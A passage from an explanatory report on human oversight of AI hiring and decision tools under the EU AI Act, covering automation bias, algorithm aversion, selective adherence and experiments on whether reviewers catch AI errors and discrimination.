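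Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suspect that providers may find it safer to encourage reviewers to override too often, because the Act warns against relying too much on an AI system but not against relying on it too little. They acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to preserve human autonomy. But the extra errors harm the deployer and the people whose correct results a reviewer overturns. Where faults are rare, as in the example with 95 wrongful rejections, that harm can be large.

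### Checking a statement against its source

All these calculations depend on someone being able to establish which outputs were faulty. A reviewer can often do this for false statements. The recruiter, for example, can open the CV and check whether the employment gap is there.

Without the CV, the recruiter can judge only whether the sentence sounds plausible, and an invented eight-month gap sounds as plausible as a real one. In the theory's terms, the two bell curves then overlap almost completely. Moving the threshold can't separate them, so the recruiter needs more evidence.

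A general warning is also no substitute for the source. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) are developing a test of how well job candidates work with AI. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they observe that knowing that models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. They therefore want candidates to do the checking, which they model using signal detection theory.

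People correct errors only in part, even with the evidence in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list on the same page showed which of the five answers were right. In one version, four were right and the fair mark was 8, so a teacher who kept the proposed mark would have been 3 points off. On average, the teachers' marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the researchers attributed the proposed mark to a colleague, and about 1.6 points when they attributed it to an AI system. This was one exercise in an online survey, so it may not reflect how carefully teachers mark their own students. Still, the teachers only had to count the right answers, and many did not fully correct the mark, for psychological reasons that go beyond a lack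 of information.

A reviewer cannot check some faults in a text against a particular line in the source. For example, "limited leadership potential" is a judgement, so a recruiter can read the whole CV and still be unable to say whether it is true. Omissions are even harder to notice, because a recruiter who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

### Single cases and patterns

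Bias in a ranking is more like the phrase about leadership than the invented gap. To conclude that a woman's low rank is discriminatory, a recruiter has to decide that the rank is unjust and that her sex is the reason. Jakob and colleagues explain that both steps are difficult because people often have no agreed standard for a just result and often lack a comparison case. For example, someone who sees a civil servant being rude to an immigrant may not know how that civil servant treats everyone else. Similarly, the recruiter rarely has a man's CV that is otherwise identical to the woman's.

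Their experiments tested how well people detect bias when they have much of what reviewers usually lack. Participants reviewed a company panel's decisions on pay rises, with no AI involved. They first learned the panel's merit rule from examples, until they could predict 18 of 20 decisions. Then they saw 256 close cases, each with a name, a portrait, three performance scores and the panel's decision, and flagged the decisions that might be biased. In the first study, with 247 participants, *d′* was 1.66 and *c* was 0.15, which correspond to a hit rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%.

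For close cases, this is a respectable result. But a quarter of the decisions were unjust, so the break-even ratio was only 3. The participants' ratio of about 4.6 would be too low at the 5% rate in the hiring example. They also had a clear rule for who deserved a rise, which few recruiters have, and they were only choosing cases for closer examination, where a false alarm does less harm than in a final decision.

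A reviewer can check for bias by comparing groups, even without an otherwise identical applicant from another group, but this requires numbers for each group. Laux and Ruschemeier retell an example from Langer and colleagues in which the provider of a hiring tool promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Raghavan and Kim (2026) report that many developers use this "four-fifths rule" to measure whether a tool complies with anti-discrimination law. In the example, ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%.

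A recruiter could reasonably hesitate to call this unfair, because one more invitation for a woman would have made the rates equal. Even if every applicant had the same 35% chance of an invitation, women would receive fewer invitations than men in about 41% of such rounds. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates of 30% and 40% would almost never arise by chance. They would be strong evidence of bias, but the recruiter could see it only in the totals, not in any single application.

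Reviewers can respond to some faulty outputs and still miss the pattern. After the heart-sound experiment, in which the AI system had been wrong ten times in a row, only 6 of the 48 physicians said unprompted that they had noticed it getting worse. The number rose to 18 when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system. This is one reason to have someone monitor results for whole groups.

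Even with good figures, a reviewer has to choose a standard of fairness. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that an AI system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 of the women and 40 of the men are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, yet it fails the four-fifths rule because the selection rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, below the required 80%. To select 35 from each group, it would have to pass over five qualified men and invite five unqualified women. A reviewer who checks for equal selection rates would fault the first result, while one who checks that qualified people are treated equally would fault the second. The shares of faulty outputs they catch can't be compared until someone decides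 what counts as a fault.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a reviewer who is protecting applicants' fundamental rights has to consider EU non-discrimination law, whatever definition or figure the provider has adopted. The courts have so far relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition, so the recruiter can't get a simple number from the law either.

### What overrides do to a disparity

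Suppose everyone agrees on what makes an applicant qualified, and a hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. A recruiter who finds and corrects half of these mistakes in each group lowers the rates to 10% and 5%. The gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 5, but a qualified woman is still twice as likely as a qualified man to be rejected.

Now suppose the recruiter corrects 30% of the wrongful rejections of women and 70% of those of men, perhaps because the men's careers look more familiar. The tool's mistakes still exclude 14% of qualified women and 3% of qualified men. The gap has grown to 11 percentage points, even though every override was right. An employer that counted only total errors would consider the review a success, because wrongful rejections among 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men have fallen from 300 to 170.

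In this example, the tool makes twice as many mistakes about women as about men, so the gap grows if the recruiter's hit rate for men is more than twice the hit rate for women. If the hit rate for men is higher but less than twice as high, the gap narrows, but by less than it would if the recruiter corrected mistakes about both groups at the same rate.

Jakob and colleagues found that people apply different thresholds to different groups. Their participants flagged refused pay rises more readily than granted ones, whether or not the decision was fair, with a difference of about half a standard deviation in the first study. They were also somewhat more inclined to suspect bias when the panel had refused a woman a rise or granted a man one. In a second study, the researchers reversed the panel's bias so that it favoured women. The effect of the gender stereotype nearly disappeared but did not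 reverse, so the participants had only partly learned from the cases.

This habit could help if a hiring tool disadvantages women, because the recruiter would look most closely at the cases the tool handles worst. But if the tool disadvantages men, as some language models do, the recruiter could end up correcting more of the women's cases and widening the gap.

Wrongful overrides can add another disparity, and Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases that the AI system did not have. Suppose the recruiter who corrects half of the mistakes in each group also removes 5% of the qualified women whom the tool had shortlisted, but none of the qualified men. Because the tool had shortlisted 80% of qualified women, these removals affect another 4% of all qualified women. In total, 14% of qualified women and 5% of qualified men are left off the shortlist, and the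 gap rises back to 9 points.

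## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

A recruiter with the CV open and enough time to read it can still approve a summary that contains an invented employment gap, or overturn a correct ranking. The two mistakes have different causes, and a measure that reduces one can increase the other.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two types of error, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call commission and omission errors in *Stuck on Suggestions*. A recruiter makes a commission error by following a wrong cue, such as asking an applicant about the invented gap because the summary mentions it. An omission error occurs if the tool normally flags doubtful certificates and the recruiter misses a forged one because no flag appeared.

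Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both errors by where people direct their attention. In the experiments they reviewed, both experts and novices became complacent when other tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. This is understandable, since opening a CV to check an AI-generated summary takes effort and usually just confirms the summary.

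To isolate automation bias, researchers need to know what a person would have answered without the AI system. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They counted the cases in which an expert had been right alone but gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This happened about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range found in older medical studies. The experts might have changed some of those answers on a second look anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. The experts were still more accurate overall with the AI system, because its advice corrected more errors than it caused.

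Human oversight is meant to guard against discrimination, so advice that is consistently wrong in one direction is more worrying than advice with random errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations did not remove the effect.

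### Anchoring and time pressure

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees on their own later judgement. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − own first answer) / (advice − own first answer)

The weight given to advice is 0 when a person ignores it and 1 when they adopt it completely. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI system estimates 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate.

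That is not necessarily too much. Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and about equally good, and people in other studies moved only about 30% of the way towards advice. The harm comes when reviewers give bad advice the same weight as good advice. Anchoring also happens when people think the advice is human. The Greek teachers failed to fully correct a proposed mark even when they believed a colleague had proposed it.

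Rosbach and colleagues also set a time limit for half of the images. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI system. They did not abandon right answers more often, but when they abandoned one, their final answer was further from the truth. In other experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it, so the result may not carry over to hiring.

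Experts who had been confident when working alone relied less on the AI system's advice, as did the more experienced ones, but those who felt more confident while using the system relied on it more. An employer therefore can't take a recruiter's confidence in the reviewed result as evidence of careful checking.

### Rare faults and fading skills

When faults are rare, a reviewer has good reason to be less suspicious. In signal detection theory, the threshold that minimises total errors depends on *p*, the share of outputs that are faulty:

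*c* = ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / *d′*

The recruiter from the earlier example has a *d′* of about 1.8. At the best threshold, and with equally close attention in each case, this recruiter would catch 82% of faults if half of all outputs were faulty, 23% if 5% were, and only 5% if 1% were.

Reviewers may also become less vigilant over time. Someone who has read a hundred accurate summaries may stop opening the CVs. Suppose the recruiter approves half of the outputs unread. The hit rate falls from 70% to 35% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, which lowers *d′* from 1.8 to about 1.3. A stricter threshold would leave *d′* unchanged, so an employer that tests reviewers with known faults can distinguish caution from inattention.

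Reviewers don't always become as lenient as the formula recommends. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment overruled the AI system too often while it was still mostly right. They had no feedback on how rare its mistakes were. A recruiter who checks 40 summaries a day, 1% of them faulty, sees a faulty one every two or three days and never learns about the ones they miss.

Over months, reviewers may also lose the skill to check outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, warns that automation bias undermines competence because it discourages active reasoning and verification. A recruiter who has read only summaries for a year has had little practice judging full career histories, and may come to depend on the summaries even more. There is less evidence for this than for the other causes, because most experiments are too short for a skill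 to fade. The greater reliance of less experienced pathologists fits this explanation, but that comparison is between different people, not the same people over time.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. Laux and Ruschemeier cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A recruiter who has found one invented gap might stop trusting even the many accurate summaries.

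*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, suggests further reasons why people overrule good systems. They underestimate how accurate the systems are, even when they have seen the figures, and accept the same advice more readily when it comes from a person. They also want to contribute something. This desire is especially likely to affect reviewers, whose job is to find faults and who may feel useless after approving 200 outputs in a row.

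But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Both conditions usually apply to reviewers, so a recruiter, for example, may well be more sceptical than the lay participants.

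Aversion to AI, or relying on it too little, can do more harm than relying on it too much, as it did in a 2024 study of medical imaging by Gaube and others, cited in In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*.

### Selective adherence

A reviewer can also trust the same system too much in some cases and too little in others. This can happen through selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, cited in Laux and Ruschemeier) tested for it in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

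In the first study, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, the researchers varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A third study, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective adherence is mixed, and none of it shows that an algorithm creates the prejudice.

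An algorithm can appear to confirm a reviewer's prejudice. Suppose a recruiter believes that women are likely to leave a job early, and the hiring tool ranks women too low because it learned from past recruiters who believed the same. The recruiter sees a woman's low rank as independent confirmation, although it reflects the same prejudice. When the tool ranks a promising man low, the recruiter finds the result odd and checks it.

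The overrides can then mislead whoever maintains the tool. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly rejected 200 women and 100 men, and the recruiter corrected 30% of the errors about women and 70% of those about men. The log would therefore contain 60 corrections for women and 70 for men. A provider that relied on it would conclude that the tool was slightly harsher on men, although it wrongly rejected twice as many women. If the provider retrained the tool on the recruiter's final decisions, the next version would learn the recruiter's prejudice as well as the tool's existing bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment on how people's own preferences combine with a biased system.

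### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

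The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, with the same screen and the same AI accuracy of 73%, shows the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
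| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, which had only two possible answers, people must have overturned more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. This is a problem for oversight because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks where they expect it to outperform their staff.

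The experiments used mostly older kinds of AI, but an October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), found losses with generative AI too. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap widely. There had been some hope that the losses would disappear, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction in its studies from 2022 and 2023.

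That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it also lags behind the newest models. Results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In most oversight, the reviewer instead judges an answer the AI has already completed.

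Individual studies since then have had mixed results on whether people working with AI outperform the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also did better than they had unaided on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

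Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooling separate diagnoses from people and AI systems was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors. This supports combining independent judgements. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement loses some of that independence through anchoring.

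### How better systems make review harder

In-Mind's article on oversight describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool that is right for 90% of patients, supervised by doctors who are right for 80%. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the tool and doctor make mistakes independently. Out of 100 patients, they will disagree on 26, and the doctor will be right about 8 of those. A doctor who always sticks to their own view would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the tool's accuracy, the doctor needs some way to recognise those 8 patients.

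Now suppose the tool improves to 98% accuracy and the doctor does not improve. They will disagree on 212 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor will be right about only 16 of them. That is about one in 13, down from nearly a third before. The tool does far less harm than it did, but the doctor's disagreement is a much weaker sign that the tool has made a mistake.

Those mistakes may also be harder to see. A crude CV reader might produce an impossible date, which a recruiter would notice, but a language model writes a false statement such as "took a career break from March to November 2021" in the same fluent style as its accurate sentences. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that the fluent explanations that come with these outputs make them more credible than older automated advice, though it doesn't test this. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which *AI Consilium*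 also summarises, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

Plausible faults reduce *d′*. Suppose it fell from 1.8 to 1 for the recruiter whose outputs are faulty 5% of the time. At the threshold that minimizes total errors, the recruiter would catch less than 1% of the faults, down from 23%. If both kinds of error mattered equally, the recruiter would do best to approve almost everything.

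### Automation bias in Article 14

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, on awareness of automation bias, is the first rule in EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why lawmakers included it. The European Parliament had referred to experiments showing that people may trust AI over their own judgement, but this explanation is not in the final recitals, which set out the Act's reasons.

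The Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, selective adherence or any other cognitive bias in reviewers. A provider could therefore meet the Act's specific duty on reviewer bias by warning recruiters not to rely too much on the tool, even if their actual mistake is to believe its low scores for women and question its low scores for men. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer a rule covering all relevant biases. Since an amendment is unlikely, they suggest that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

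Responsibility for automation bias is also unclear. The duty to address it falls on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the employer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Suppose a recruiter approves 50 false summaries at the end of a ten-hour shift. The provider could blame the long shift, while the employer could blame a screen that made approval too easy. Article 26, which sets out the employer's duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier sensibly argue that the employer must still address the causes it controls, though courts don't have to accept their reading.

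Proving a violation would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong approval could be an ordinary mistake. An expert would need to examine a series of decisions, and might look for signs such as approvals only seconds apart. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than issue a warning, because Article 14 requires effective oversight.

The exemption for tools that detect patterns in past human decisions leaves another gap. It relies on proper human review, which offers little protection if reviewers over-rely on the tool. Yet the duty concerning automation bias doesn't apply, because the tool is not high-risk.

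Compliance with Article 14 also doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the General Data Protection Regulation. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score had been decisive, even if a person formally made the final decision. An employer could give its recruiters every required warning and still be making automated decisions if the recruiters simply follow the ranking.

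### Whether awareness is enough

The research gives little reason to expect a general warning to help much. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still showed automation bias. Because all of them had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

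More specific information may help. In a personnel selection experiment that Laux and Ruschemeier cite, participants who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also tended to choose more suitable applicants, although this correlation doesn't prove that the information improved their choices. A notice that the hiring tool's summaries sometimes contain invented employment dates would give recruiters something specific to check, unlike a notice about automation bias.

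## Experiments on whether oversight reduces discrimination

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether people who can overrule a biased AI system prevent it from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI system meant to be fair, and the rest had advice from one that took gender and nationality into account.

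### How the Joint Research Centre set up its test

The applicants were 528 members of the public. Their job was an artificial one, to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a trust game, in which each received a loan of 100 points that grew to 300 and decided how much to repay. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points. Hiring professionals later earned more money if they picked applicants who had solved many sums, and bankers earned more if they picked applicants who had repaid a lot.

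The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would score in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, because the researchers had tried a standard software toolkit and could not correct the bias satisfactorily for both at once. Without them, accuracy fell from about 91% to 85%. Both generic models, one for hiring and one for lending, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

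Each professional first said which characteristics they valued in an applicant, then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The AI system graded each applicant from double minus to double plus, on each characteristic and overall. The researchers told people with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told people with the fair AI that it minimised the influence of both. Everyone could ignore the grades.

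### What the advice changed

The professionals followed both AIs equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair AI more, but professionals who knew that their AI discriminated followed it just as much and afterwards rated it no less fair.

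Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This gap disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the conference paper, became a gap against women with the generic AI. The results are less clear in the detailed analysis in the longer report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). There, both AIs reduced the overall gap, the reversal against women appeared among male professionals, and the generic AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence. The evidence that the generic AI moved choices away from women is therefore stronger than the evidence that women ended up worse off than men.

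The effect on nationality is clearer. The generic AI graded Germans higher, and professionals who saw its grades chose Italians less often. This included Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when deciding alone. German professionals still preferred German applicants with the fair AI, even though it gave no grade for nationality.

The professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians also chose them more often, and this link was about equally strong with either AI and with none. This eases a concern raised by the economist T. A. Khan, who argued that accurate and unbiased advice could make a prejudiced person's discrimination more precise. For example, a manager might hire a woman only if she is at least two points better than the man. If her true score is 7 and his is 6, a manager with perfect advice sees the one-point gap and hires the man.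 Without advice, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it.

### How people can ignore advice and still be swayed by it

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an article by the team behind the study, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the advice changing who was selected, since overseers could ignore most of it and still follow it in some cases.

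Suppose professionals deciding alone choose the woman in 54% of pairs of one man and one woman. An AI then recommends the man in every pair, which raises his chance of being chosen by only 6 percentage points, from 46% to 52%. The professionals seem very independent because they still reject the advice 48% of the time, but they now favor men overall because the AI pushed every choice in the same direction. An employer that judged its recruiters by how often they overrule the tool would miss this reversal.

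Aversion fairly describes part of the result. With the generic AI, the applicants whom bankers chose repaid about 110 points on average, while those the AI recommended would have repaid about 120, so the bankers rejected advice that would have earned them more. But no group received the same advice from a person, so the experiment can't show whether the professionals distrusted an algorithm or would have ignored any adviser. Without AI, they did no better than picking applicants at random, so some may have been guessing.

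Gaudeul and colleagues also say that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This could reflect selective adherence, but it could also happen if a recruiter's preference and the AI's advice independently influence the choice. The recruiter would then agree with the AI more often when the two match, without trusting it any more. The finding that preferences mattered equally with and without AI fits this simpler explanation.

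EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". This is right compared with people deciding alone, since Italians did worse once the generic AI was involved. But a safeguard should also be compared with the AI deciding by itself. The professionals rejected nearly half of even the strongest recommendations, so their choices must have been less skewed towards men than the generic AI's own. This was still hardly good oversight, because a coin toss would have reduced the bias about as much, and the professionals discarded the useful parts of the advice along with the bias.

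### Sums, incentives and a narrow idea of fairness

Professional experience was unlikely to help much with the task, because knowing about careers gives a recruiter no special insight into how many sums a stranger on a middle income can solve in five minutes. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals saw the experiment as relevant to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics and the AI's ability to rate an interview.

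The incentives also make the result harder to interpret. The generic AI predicted better, and bankers who always followed it would have earned more than those who always followed the fair AI. Someone who accepted its advice may have been pursuing a bonus rather than trusting the AI too much. Real employers can also create incentives that conflict with fairness. In the interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and would not challenge its guidelines.

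The label "fair" is also too strong, because the models still used income. Men in both countries earn more on average, so the models could have disadvantaged women indirectly. The experiment therefore tested what happens when an AI stops scoring people on gender and nationality, which is a narrower test than using a system with fair results.

The explicit warning about discrimination was also unusual. A recruiter using the hiring tool from the earlier example would get no such warning and would have to discover the tool's bias against women. Professionals made discouragingly little use of such a clear warning, though a sentence about an adding game may be less persuasive than evidence about an employer's own applicants.

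### Screening CVs without a warning

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested people who had no such warning. They recruited 528 people in the United States and told them that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were white men, and the other two were men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, to hide the study's purpose and to reveal who wasn't paying attention.

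Only four candidates were qualified, so a careful participant had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates were the majority of those chosen. Each participant completed four scenarios, the first without AI and the others with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status for some participants and contradicted them for others. The researchers simulated the recommendations but based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates.

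These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
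| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Human review reduced only severe bias, and only by about 10 percentage points. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Participants showed no measurable racial preference when they worked without AI, so the bias in their final choices came from the recommendations.

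The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants needed some way to break the tie, and following the AI did not make their shortlist any worse. They also could not easily recognise a pattern, because each saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased scenario. It would therefore be too harsh to call their behaviour blind obedience. But many real recruiters are in the same position. When several applicants are equally suitable, a recruiter can accept a biased recommendation each time and find a good reason for every choice.

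Inattention was also a problem, with participants choosing the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%). The researchers excluded those trials and others affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526. The results therefore describe people who had at least noticed that one CV didn't fit the job.

Doubting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant changed their choices by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead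 author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Based on these figures, bias seems to be obvious to people mainly when it matches a stereotype they already know.

Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test first seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The effect needs further research before employers rely on it.

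Wilson's participants followed the AI far more closely than the Joint Research Centre's professionals did, but the experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Wilson and colleagues used equally qualified candidates, simple recommendations and a time limit, and they gave no warning about bias. Their participants were also members of the public, although those with hiring experience were no less influenced by the AI.

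### Cases where a disparity shrank

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, provide a more encouraging example. They search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can check or skip before searching themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months and compared how often qualified women and men were selected. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the AI's, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

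The second step matters because it let the Jobindex recruiters add women whom the AI had left out, which recruiters can't do if they can only accept or reject the AI's suggestions. The Jobindex recruiters didn't see candidates' names, photos or gender, so they can't have set out to balance the list. Perhaps their searches reached suitable people whom the AI had ranked too low.

The study examined real recruitment, but it wasn't a randomised experiment. Recruiters decided when to check the recommendations, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. If they checked more often in fields with a more even mix of candidates, combining recruiters with AI would look fairer than it was. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the company doesn't know which of the contacted candidates were hired. The result is still important because Kaya and Bogers compared all the relevant alternatives: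 people alone, AI alone and both together.

A small experiment on parole decisions also found an improvement. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or refuse parole. The researchers used the same criminal histories for Black and white men and women, so no group had a worse record. Every participant made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the charts, participants showed less bias by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone.

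That doesn't mean the participants had corrected a biased AI, because Daish and colleagues had balanced the recommendations in advance and generated the bias figures in the charts at random. Adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer than balanced recommendations alone, so most of the benefit probably came from the recommendations. As with the Joint Research Centre's fair AI, a better system helped people discriminate less. But Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which people chose from lists that an AI had balanced by gender, and the bias shrank in some professions but persisted in those where people had strong preferences.

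### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

Recruiters who have used a biased hiring tool may still judge applicants as the tool did after their employer switches it off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments that tested for this kind of carry-over. Participants classified images in a task modelled on medical diagnosis. Some began with the help of an AI that consistently made the same mistake, then continued without it.

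The people who had used the AI made more errors than the others, both while using it and afterwards. In two of the experiments, the researchers traced the later errors to the type of image that the AI had misclassified. Participants also repeated the mistake on new images, so they had learned a faulty rule, not just remembered particular answers. University students took part in the first experiment and online volunteers in the other two, and none of them had a doctor's training.

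People can pick up an AI's bias even if they answer before seeing its answer. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether they were mostly happy or mostly sad. They then saw a biased AI's answer, which they could adopt or ignore. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. Over time, their own judgements also became more biased. Asking recruiters to rate applicants before they see the AI's ranking may therefore protect their early decisions better than their later ones.

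*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 follow-up on the medical-style task, found that participants took on less of the AI's bias if they had been warned that it could make mistakes. The Joint Research Centre's warning had no such effect. This may be because people classifying an image can check the AI's answer against what they see, while the professionals could not check who was good at sums.

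Carry-over also complicates tests of oversight. An employer might have its recruiters assess a sample of applicants without the tool and use the result as an unbiased benchmark. If those recruiters have worked with the tool for a year, their judgements may already contain its bias, and the comparison would make the tool look fairer than it is.

### Trained staff with real authority

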